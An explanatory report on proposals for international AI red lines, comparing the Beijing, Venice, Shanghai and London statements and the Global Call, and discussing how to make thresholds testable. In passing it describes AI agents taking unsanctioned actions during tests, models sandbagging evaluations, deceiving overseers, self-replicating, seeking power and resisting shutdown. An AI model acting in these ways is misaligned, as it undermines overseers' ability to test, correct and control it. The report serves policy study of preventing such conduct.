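# International red lines for AI: thresholds for misuse and loss of control

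## What a red line for AI is

A red line for AI is a limit that states agree no AI system, and no user of one, may ever cross. It can restrict how people use AI or what an AI system is able to do. Chinese and Western scientists proposed five such limits in Beijing in March 2024. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil-society campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

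In April 2026 governments had to deal with a dangerous new ability without any such agreement. On 7 April the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest general capability of its time. The British government's AI Security Institute ran an evaluation of it, a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The model had to carry out a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute thinks would take a human about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. However, the testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, nobody was defending that network, and the model was not penalised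 for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but the institute could not say how the model would fare against well-defended ones.

Officials improvised their response. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting on the day of the announcement. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, said that the precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" while officials worked out what to do. In Britain, two ministers, Kendall and Jarvis, warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (2026) that new models were becoming capable of work that used to need rare expertise. Holding back the release depended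 on Anthropic's consent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the British institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, so it could not order anything.

Suppose states had agreed beforehand that nobody may release a model able to take over a corporate network unaided until the developer has shown adequate safeguards. (A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capable model from causing harm, such as refusing requests, restricting access or protecting the model from theft.) The institute's result would then have required Anthropic to hold the model back, whatever its own view. A less careful developer in another country that reached the same ability a few months later would have had the same duty. Officials would still have had to warn the banks. If the agreement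 did not define "able", they might also have spent April arguing over whether 3 successes in 10 against an undefended network was enough, and the agreement would have been of little use to them.

### Thresholds, compute limits and principles

Several neighbouring terms get mixed up with "red line", and the differences matter once anyone tries to write an agreement.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, probability and severity taken together, above which a risk counts as unacceptable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that builds such an estimate from the frequency of attempts, the chance of success and the size of the damage. In the simplest case these multiply:

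expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, people attempt a harmful task 20 times a year, with a 1% chance of success each time, and each success causes $500 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model raises the chance of success to 3%, expected harm rises to $300 million. The model's uplift is this increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using the tools already available. If the likely victims then repair their systems and the chance falls back to 1%, expected harm returns to $100 million, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

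Jackson and colleagues insist that capabilities are sources of risk, not risks in themselves. A risk threshold is hard to enforce because nobody can observe future attempts to cause harm. The usual substitute is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability that triggers a stated response. An institute can, for example, count how many of the 32 steps in a test a model completes. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is closer to a risk threshold. Jackson and colleagues summarize it as concerning risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, which quantifies severity but not probability.

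A red line for AI forbids something, so crossing it is a breach. Reaching a capability threshold need not be a violation, since a company may add the safeguards its policy calls for and continue. An agreement can combine the two by forbidding anyone to continue past a capability threshold without taking the agreed action.

A limit on training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is less directly tied to harm. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and SB 53 reserves the term "frontier model" for those above 10^26. Both laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, and neither prohibits training models above them. Compute is easy to count, but it becomes a less reliable guide to risk over time. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), which records a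 meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, notes that more efficient algorithms may deliver advanced capabilities with much less compute than before, so a fixed threshold would miss those models.

A red line applies regardless of other considerations, whereas an ethical principle, such as respect for human autonomy, is weighed against them. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a former researcher at a frontier laboratory calls red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Industry seems to have recognised the difference early. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) recounts that members of the European Commission's expert group on AI, set up in 2018, soon described industry pressure that led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations.

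### Lines on use and lines on capability

A use red line limits what people or states may do with an AI system. The usual example is a ban on letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, a principle that the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says the United States and China already share. A capability red line limits what a system may be able to do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The campaign's examples include a ban on developing or deploying systems that can replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation.

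A tester can look for a capability before a model is released but, as Schwab and colleagues observe, authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it. For example, an institute can put a model on an isolated computer, tell it to copy itself to a second machine and watch what happens, but no test of the model will reveal that a general staff plans to connect it to its missiles. The main reason to want red lines on capability is that punishment is a poor remedy for irreversible harm.

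Red lines that ban a capability also have drawbacks. The skills that let a model break into a network also help the people defending it, so a ban would deprive defenders as well as attackers. It is also easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. Mythos Preview kept getting further into the simulated attack as the AI Security Institute raised the model's computing budget to the maximum the institute had set, and the institute expects a larger budget would have produced a better score.

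Existing prohibitions mostly target how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues collected 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI from twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States, China and all defence law. Of these, 90 forbid a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome, meaning a specified harmful result however it came about. About half of the bans on use are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the bans on capability. Most of the prohibitions with legal force therefore apply only after misconduct has occurred, because those that a tester could apply in advance are mostly advisory.

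Some writers use the term "behaviours" where others use "capabilities". The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) contrasts forbidden uses with actions that an AI system must not take even when a person asks for them. The two terms overlap, but they differ in the common case where a safeguard stops a model from showing a behaviour it is capable of. For example, a model may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuse to do so. Whether that model is over the line depends on whether testers leave its safeguards on or switch them off, so an agreement has to specify which.

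A red line can often address the same harm by restricting either how people use AI or how AI systems behave, and the choice determines who has to act and when. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, gives surveillance as an example of both. A state can forbid people to use AI for mass surveillance of public places, or it can require developers to build systems that will not carry it out even when instructed to.

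### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person, group or state deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. For example, a criminal might use a model like Mythos Preview to attack a hospital's network. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the AI Security Institute and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. Such events are a loss of control only if the operators also could not reliably correct or stop the agents.

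A ban on use does little about loss of control, because no person is using the system for the forbidden purpose. Red lines for loss of control therefore tend to concern what a system can do, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown. Another candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems, which in turn develop better ones, with little human involvement. The worry is that capabilities could then grow faster than people can test them.

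Open-weight models make both kinds of danger harder to manage. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run the model or alter it to remove its refusals. A company that serves a model from its own computers can cut off a customer or withdraw the model altogether, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model achieves very little because nobody can recall the published parameters. Testing these models before publication therefore matters most.

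### The six parts of a complete line

A red line would have needed six parts to settle the April case. The right-hand column of the table gives invented wording for each part to show how much detail it needs.

| Part | Question | Illustrative wording for a line on cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thing prohibited | What may nobody do, or build? | Releasing, without adequate safeguards, a model that can take over a corporate network unaided |
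| Threshold | How much is too much? | Full takeover of a defended network in at least 2 of 10 attempts |
| Test | How does anyone find out? | A fixed set of simulated networks and a fixed computing budget, with the model's refusals switched off |
| Party bound | Whose duty is it? | Each state, for every developer on its territory |
| Check on compliance | How do the others know? | Outside inspectors see the results and confirm that the released model is the one the testers examined |
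| Consequence | What follows a breach? | The state stops the release and informs the other parties, which bar the model from their own markets until its safeguards pass |

Arms-control negotiators use the term "verification" for how one party to an agreement checks that another is complying with it.

Without its threshold, this line would not settle whether the April result, three takeovers in ten attempts, was a breach. One government could say that a model which succeeds three times in ten plainly can take over a network. The developer's government could answer that nobody was defending the network and that the model failed seven times. Both would be reading the text honestly, and the inspectors could only confirm a score that nobody disputes. The release would go ahead while the diplomats argued. With the threshold, the result would clearly not count as a breach, because the simulated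 network had no defenders. That answer might be unwelcome, and the institute would need to build a harder test.

Existing prohibitions are often incomplete. None of the 127 that Schwab and colleagues collected defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect, and 56% do not specify who would detect a breach. Those that do provide for detection most often rely on the regulated party to monitor itself. Absolute bans provide for detection less often than conditional ones, and 27 of the 39 name no means of detection. Scientists' statements have different gaps. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a 2023 text from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series of meetings that later produced the Beijing statement. Under that text, crossing a line would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system". The quoted passage sets a severe consequence,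 but it only recommends that the lines be defined.

The OECD essay argues that drafters must define a red line's threshold precisely enough for a tester to apply it. It compares "power-seeking", which might cover any system that asks for more computing time, with self-replication, which involves actions a tester can identify. The essay proposes defining what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. However, one participant in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* holds that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it moves from the risk behind it. A score on a named test is easy to check, but a model can pass or fail for reasons that have little to do with danger. Both points seem right, which suggests that an agreement needs a way to revise its tests without renegotiating the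 prohibition.

### Light commitments

A light commitment leaves AI development free below an agreed threshold and requires specified action only once a developer reaches it. It lies between having no agreement, as in April 2026, and a treaty that halts the development of advanced AI from the day it takes effect. The Future Society reports a similar idea from a meeting, called "capability-based stop-gaps", in which thresholds that are yet to be defined would automatically trigger stricter limits before a wider loss of control could occur. Participants broadly preferred incremental steps through existing coalitions and laws to waiting for an ambitious treaty, because they expected governments to avoid binding constraints for now.

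"Light" describes the burden below the threshold. The parties can make the consequences at the threshold as heavy as they choose, and the stop-gaps discussed in London could extend to stopping development entirely. OpenAI's policy, as the *Global Call* quotes it, requires the company to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Even a light commitment imposes some burden below the threshold, because a government cannot know that a developer has reached the line unless somebody has been testing its models. The tests and inspectors therefore need to be in place before any model gets there.

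## The Beijing statement and the red lines proposed since

In March 2024, scientists meeting in Beijing proposed five red lines for AI, which they had no power to enforce. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of unofficial meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. Four professors convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023. They were Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Participants in the Oxford dialogue recommended that someone define red lines.

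The Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the Beijing dialogue together with the Beijing Academy of AI. The organisers' web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, lists 25 signatories of the Beijing statement. All four founders signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. The Chinese signatories included the chief executive of the AI developer Zhipu, the head of research at ByteDance and the former diplomat Fu Ying. Nobody on the list worked for a Western frontier developer, though an Anthropic researcher signed the next statement six months later.

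On the second day the scientists presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company heads. According to the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The organisers did not name the officials or report any promise from them, so their enthusiasm may have been little more than politeness. Zhang, a founder of the dialogues, later said in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, had used the dialogues' statements as a reference for policy and regulation, but he gave no example.

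Outside observers are more cautious. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), credits such unofficial dialogues with informing later talks between governments. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats the founding of CnAISDA, a Chinese AI safety association, as a sign that safety ideas from abroad can spread through Chinese policy circles, but leaves open how much influence the association will have in China.

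### The wording of the five lines

All five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) restrict AI systems rather than the people who use them. The statement therefore doesn't include a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception limit what a system is "able to" do, the line on power seeking limits what it does, and the line on weapons limits how much it adds to what people can do.

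The replication line forbids any system that can "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Building new AI systems of similar or greater ability also counts. A system that could copy itself in this way is over the line even if it never has. Approval alone is not enough, because a model that can copy itself unaided when its operators agree can also do so when they refuse. To comply, a developer has to make copying depend on something only a person can supply, such as access to a second computer. The restriction on improvement is harder to apply. If an AI agent writes most of the code for its successor while engineers approve each step, the agent has human assistance, but the text contains no measure of how much is enough.

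Under the red line on power seeking, an AI system should not "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". A system that could seize its operator's accounts but never tries to does not breach it. Testers may catch a breach, but they cannot show before release that none will ever happen. "Unduly" also implies that some increases in power are acceptable. Suppose a company asks an agent to organise a conference, and the agent opens an account with a supplier, hires a contractor and gives itself administrator rights on the booking system. Each step increases what the agent can do. Most people would accept the account and few would accept the administrator rights, but the wording does not settle which steps are allowed. The organisers' press release added to the ambiguity by describing a ban on developing systems that "can" seek power, which would be much wider because almost any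 capable agent can do so.

On weapons, the scientists wrote that AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Applying this limit on uplift requires a baseline and a numerical threshold for "substantially". In a hypothetical trial, 2 of 100 novices produce a workable design using only the internet, and 6 of 100 do so with a model's help. The model triples their success rate, but 94 still fail. The same model might raise the success rate of experts from 50 in 100 to 60, a much smaller proportional increase but more additional successes. Either result could count as substantial. "Actors" covers novices, experts and governments, and "design" excludes obtaining the materials, making the weapon and releasing it.

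The same sentence also rules out violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions. It is unclear whether this means that an AI system must not help people violate them or must not violate them itself. Only the first reading makes legal sense, because the conventions bind states. Safeguards can keep a model from crossing the weapons red line, since a model that reliably refuses to help does not increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. They are less useful for the replication red line, which a system crosses if it is able to copy itself, even if it declines to.

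The Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks forbids any system that can "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The word "autonomously" excludes attacks that a criminal directs step by step with a model's help, however great the damage. The statement gives no figure for "serious", and a loss that ruins a small firm would barely affect a large bank. Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, and such attacks might easily bankrupt them, so on a plain reading the model had crossed the line. A government that measured seriousness against its national economy would disagree. Testers also cannot observe a financial loss on a simulated network, so they have to measure something that usually comes before one, such as full takeover of the network.

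The red line on deception forbids any system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross another red line. It protects the other four, which all depend on somebody finding out what a system can do and tends to do. A model that recognises a test and deliberately fails it, which researchers call sandbagging, can appear harmless on replication, weapons and cyberattacks at once. The line covers only deception of designers and regulators about these dangers, so a model that misleads customers about a product does not cross it.

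The word "consistently" seems to make the deception line too lenient. If a model has a 30% chance of misleading testers on any one test, and takes a separate, independent test for each of the four other lines, the chance that it misleads them at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. Few people would call a model consistently deceptive if it fails to mislead testers 70% of the time, but it would probably get at least one dangerous ability past them. The line is also hard to enforce directly, because designers would not know that a system was consistently misleading them. They could test for a weaker form of the ability by telling a model to hide a skill they know it has and checking whether a second team finds it.

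### The enforcement roadmap

The Beijing signatories wanted governments to immediately begin registering AI models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. They did not specify the thresholds. Registration would show each government which advanced systems exist in its territory and give it the means to stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would then adopt requirements that match those of other countries.

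The penalty was that if international auditors found a country's rules fell short of the agreed standard, other countries would close their markets to its AI products. This would give its developers a strong reason to want better rules. The threat would work on companies that sell abroad, provided that enough large markets took part, but it would have little effect on a military laboratory or a developer that gives its model away. Because the auditors would be judging national regulations, a country with excellent laws but lax inspectors could pass.

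The scientists placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line and could do so with rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The idea goes back to the first dialogue. In CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a press release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying a system. Russell added that developers who cannot do so should not be allowed to build or deploy it. It matters who bears the burden because tests cannot easily rule out an ability. When the evidence is inconclusive, a developer that bears the burden has to wait, whereas a regulator in that position would have to let the model through.

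IDAIS also called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The scientists did not define safety research, which makes the rule easy to game. For example, a company could count training a model to refuse dangerous requests, even though this also makes the model easier to sell.

### What changed in Venice, Shanghai and London

The Beijing signatories promised to build on their list at later dialogues. They have mostly added machinery around it or turned to narrower subjects.

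IDAIS met in Venice in September 2024 and worked on enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers to the Beijing red lines without changing them and adds "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below these thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would persuade the scientific community that the system's design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. The commitment is fairly light, since the demanding requirements begin only at the threshold. An early-warning threshold also gives regulators a margin for error, which matters when tests are crude.

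The Venice scientists acknowledged that testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model and cannot guarantee that an advanced system is safe. This makes the burden of proof much heavier than it appeared in Beijing. If test results are not enough and nobody can yet produce a convincing safety case for a very capable model, a government that applied the rule strictly would have to stop the model's release.

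The Venice text also proposed agreements between national safety authorities on registering models, reporting incidents, setting tripwires and planning for emergencies, along with international funds for research into verification. It replaced the earlier demand for a third of research budgets with a hope that these funds would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. Futurism complained that the statement was detailed about remedies but vague about the risks and how they would arise. Its reference to the Beijing statement answers only part of that complaint, because the Beijing statement also used vague words such as "unduly".

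The Shanghai dialogue of July 2025 concentrated on deception. The scientists believed that some existing systems had already shown both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. According to the organisers' summary on *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, they called for safety assurance from developers, systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The word "actions" shifted the emphasis from what AI can do towards what it does. This is understandable, since most capable models can deceive to some degree, but testers can no longer determine whether a model crosses a red line just by establishing what it can do. The scientists again met senior Chinese officials, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI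 safety in China, reports that Hinton also discussed the subject with officials in private.

The London statement departed more sharply from the earlier ones. The group met at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and its statement deals almost entirely with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in English and Chinese. The phrase "red line" does not appear in the statement, which also drops self-replication and power seeking and mentions loss of control only in a warning near the end.

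The London text addresses the threat from non-state actors, from terrorist groups to lone individuals. The signatories expected people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year, and thought some damage was already likely. They proposed that governments and developers jointly set thresholds for cyberattack capabilities that would trigger testing before deployment and a delay in release. The thresholds should rest on "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The delay, which need not be permanent, would give defenders time to repair their systems, and the signatories considered it especially important for open-weight models. Selected defenders would get early access, while other users of the most dangerous models might have to prove their identity.

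Mythos Preview shows how this differs from the Beijing approach. Under the Beijing line, nobody should have built a system able to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. The London compact would have allowed Anthropic to build the model, but required the company to submit it for testing and delay its release if it reached the threshold. The London rule is less demanding for developers, and it is far easier to imagine governments accepting it. However, a dangerous model could still be stolen, or misused inside the company, before release.

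On biology, the London signatories thought the danger was growing more slowly. They proposed that only vetted users should have access to high-consequence capabilities and datasets until broader defences mature. Developers of open-weight models should research and adopt ways to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, and companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to order should be required to screen those orders. Leading AI countries should build their own capacity to evaluate models so that the most important judgements do not rest with developers alone. States would increasingly run their own tests, a change from the Beijing statement, which required developers to supply the proof.

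The differences between the English and Chinese versions show how much drafting a treaty would still need. Non-state actors include criminal groups and other non-governmental entities in the English version, but are defined in the Chinese as actors without government authorisation. A gang that hacks on behalf of an intelligence service therefore falls under the English wording but arguably not the Chinese. The stakes given in the closing passage also differ, with trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences matter little in an appeal by scientists, but a difference over who counts as a non-state actor could wreck an agreement between governments.

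### The Global Call and the Athens Roundtable

Scientists wrote the IDAIS statements largely for governments and other experts, while the campaign behind the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* sought a wider public. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the call at a high-level UN meeting in September 2025, according to its press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025). More than 200 scientists and politicians had signed by then, as Jackson reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (2025). The total later passed 300. The signatories include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at least ten people who signed the Beijing statement, among them Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Zhang.

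The campaign's central demand is an international agreement on red lines, operational and with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its organisers set out more modest steps for the same deadline, either a UN General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that launches negotiations on a treaty. Governments could take either step and still have no enforcement in place by the deadline, so whether they have met the demand will depend on which version is used.

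The organisers offer ten examples of red lines but do not endorse any particular one, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Six examples concern uses: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and social scoring, AI systems that pose as people, harm to children, and superhuman persuasion. The other four concern behaviours: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

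The campaign's examples that overlap with the Beijing lines are worded differently. The replication example still requires human authorisation but drops the requirement for human assistance, and it covers self-improvement only if it is "significant". The weapons example drops the word "substantially", so a system that helped only slightly could cross the line. The cyber example forbids the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, so a developer could still build such an agent and keep it under control. It also covers attacks that steal login details on a large scale by deceiving people, and the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. These are closer to something a tester could measure than the Beijing line's "serious financial losses".

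After the launch the organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months. They report that the same six domains came up independently every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This is some evidence that people agree about what they fear, but "independently" is probably too strong, because the same campaign organised the workshops and its own sample list touches on all six domains. People who accept an invitation to discuss red lines are also likely to favour having them.

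One of the six workshops was the closed session at the Athens Roundtable, held in London in December 2025. The Future Society states that the red lines in its account of the session are ideas that gathered notable support but do not represent full consensus. The participants used a slightly different list of domains. They treated manipulation and children's safety as a single domain and added two others: AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice.

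The participants also found it easier to name dangers than to formulate lines against them. They identified autonomous cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. Of the two lines recorded under that heading, one would ban systems capable of hidden communication and the other would limit models' access to sensitive data, but neither would ban systems capable of carrying out such an attack. On self-improvement, they considered banning AI systems from updating their own parameters in real time. They acknowledged that AI already helps train and improve other AI, so any line would look arbitrary.

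The table compares what each list would forbid or require. It leaves out the Venice meeting, where the scientists kept the Beijing red lines, and the Shanghai meeting, where they dealt mainly with deception.

| Threat | Beijing 2024 | London 2026 | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (examples) | Athens Roundtable 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | No substantial increase in people's ability to design them | Biological misuse only: testing, vetted access and stronger safeguards | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development | No answers that help malicious actors develop them |
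| Cyberattacks | No ability to carry out seriously damaging attacks autonomously | Thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | No uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | No hidden communication; limits on access to sensitive data |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | No ability to do either without human approval and assistance | None | No systems capable of either without human authorisation | No real-time updating of a model's own parameters |
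| Power seeking | No actions that unduly increase power | None | None | No direct access to hosting hardware or large financial services |
| Deceiving overseers | No ability to do so consistently | None | None | No hidden coordination between systems |
| Resisting shutdown | None | None | No systems that people cannot immediately terminate | None |
| Military use | None | None | No AI control of nuclear launch; no killing without human control | Similar limits on both |
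| Manipulation and harm to children | None | None | Limits on both | Limits on both |
| Surveillance and justice | None | None | No social scoring or mass surveillance | No political surveillance; no criminal sentences decided by AI |

Weapons and cyberattacks are the only threats for which all four lists include a remedy, but the remedies range from banning a capability to delaying a release.

### Which threat should come first

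A first agreement covering everything in the table would probably fail. Six criteria help to choose a starting point: how severe the harm is, how much rival states share an interest in preventing it, how clear the line is, whether anyone can test for a breach, how much existing law supports the line, and how little states would have to give up.

Biological weapons and loss of control are more severe threats than cyberattacks because their harm is harder to reverse. Nobody can call back a pathogen that spreads from person to person, or easily retrieve an AI system that has copied itself onto computers its operators cannot reach. A cyberattack can shut down a hospital and kill patients, but engineers can usually restore the systems. The London signatories nevertheless gave priority to cyberattacks because they expected them sooner. Governments need to weigh both how severe a threat is and how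 soon it may arrive.

Rival states share an interest in a red line when each would suffer from the other's breach and gain little from its own. No government benefits from losing control of its own AI, so loss of control is in principle a promising subject for agreement. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes President Xi Jinping as calling for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global governance framework based on consensus. The institute compiled such remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate, but a speech does not commit any state to a particular limit. Terrorists with state-level weapons are also a common enemy, which may explain why the London text concentrates on non-state actors. Rival states have less shared interest in limiting autonomous weapons, because a state that holds back may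 expect to lose an advantage to one that does not.

A red line is clear if engineers and diplomats can agree on which side of it a system falls. The line on self-replication is clear by this standard, but the lines on power seeking and manipulation are not. The Athens participants could not settle what should count as "material" manipulation. Existing treaties help define the weapons a red line would cover, but negotiators would still have to turn "substantially" into a number.

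A clear red line may still be impossible to test. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, is easy to understand but would be very hard for outsiders to check. The Future Society describes a similar problem with autonomous weapons, where an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer is exercising judgement or just approving whatever the machine recommends. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test, since testers can let a model attack a simulated network. Tests of biological capabilities need indirect measures, because no responsible laboratory would ask volunteers to make a pandemic pathogen. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by the Tsinghua scholar Dong, proposes that scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere decide together which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. They could also work out how to check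 results without exposing trade secrets. Dong accepts that verification cannot settle every political question, including where to place the lines.

Existing law best supports a red line on biological and chemical weapons. International conventions already prohibit these weapons, so governments would be applying an existing ban to assistance from AI. Several Athens participants preferred this to negotiating a new treaty, which they feared would be weaker. They suggested extending the conventions to AI through strategic litigation and rulings by international courts. No comparable treaty covers loss of control. Criminal law covers many cyberattacks, but states have not renounced cyber weapons as they have renounced biological ones.

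How much states would give up depends on the details of each red line, which broad labels can hide. A state that honours the biological and chemical weapons conventions would lose no permitted weapon by agreeing that AI must not help anyone make biological or chemical weapons. But the Beijing phrase "weapons of mass destruction" also includes nuclear weapons, and "actors" includes governments. Read literally, the statement could stop nuclear powers from using AI in their own weapons laboratories, which none is likely to accept. Intelligence agencies would lose a tool they value under a ban on systems able to carry out serious cyberattacks, but they would lose much less under the London delay. A limit on self-replication would take little from anyone, but a limit on self-improvement could slow research at every leading developer.

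On these criteria, AI help with biological and chemical weapons is the best candidate for a first red line, especially if the agreement concerns non-state actors and leaves nuclear weapons aside. Cyberattacks are arguably more urgent and are easier to test, so states could pursue a rule on testing and delayed release at the same time. Within loss of control, self-replication is a more practical starting point than self-improvement or power seeking. In all three cases, states would give up little by accepting a limit, which makes agreement easier but may also mean that the limit changes nothing. Even an agreement that takes no weapons away from anyone has to require developers to test models they would rather release immediately, and to withhold those that fail.

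## How a red line becomes a threshold that can be tested

An agreement can require developers to withhold a model that fails a test, but only if the test has a pass mark. The Beijing line on weapons has no pass mark, because it doesn't specify how large an increase counts as "substantially increase the ability". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) offers a standard for any replacement, which is that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict.

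### Why developers measure capability instead of risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes risk thresholds, which limit expected harm, from the capability thresholds that stand in for them. In its example of a risk threshold, an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points.

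Safety thresholds in other industries specify both a harm and its maximum acceptable probability. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing must have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

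Those limits work because engineers can list most of the ways an aircraft or a reactor might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system in open-ended settings. There are also few past incidents to learn from, and no single body has all the relevant knowledge. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them.

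Because capabilities are easier to measure than risk, Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to harm, to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become unacceptable. That level becomes the capability threshold, and decisions about releasing models depend mainly on it.

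A company that skips the first stage might set its thresholds for biology and for cyberattacks at very different levels of danger without noticing, and so spend its safety budget in the wrong place. Koessler and colleagues thought in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the model have no access to it.

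### From the phrase to the test

Turning "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" into a test requires a series of decisions, each of which narrows the phrase's meaning.

Drafters have to name a specific harm. "Weapons of mass destruction" covers too many things for one test, so they might begin with an attack using a known pathogen. The narrower the harm, the stricter the limit on it should be, because it makes up a smaller part of the total risk. US regulators used to apply separate limits of 30 in a million to the dangers of debris, toxic gas and blast from a rocket launch. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new limit looks three times as lenient but allows about the same total risk. Drafters also need to choose a period, because a limit on harm within twelve months would miss a weapon that takes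 three years to build.

The drafters next specify the actor. A model may help novices and experts to very different degrees, so one threshold cannot cover both. Suppose the drafters choose novices with some university biology.

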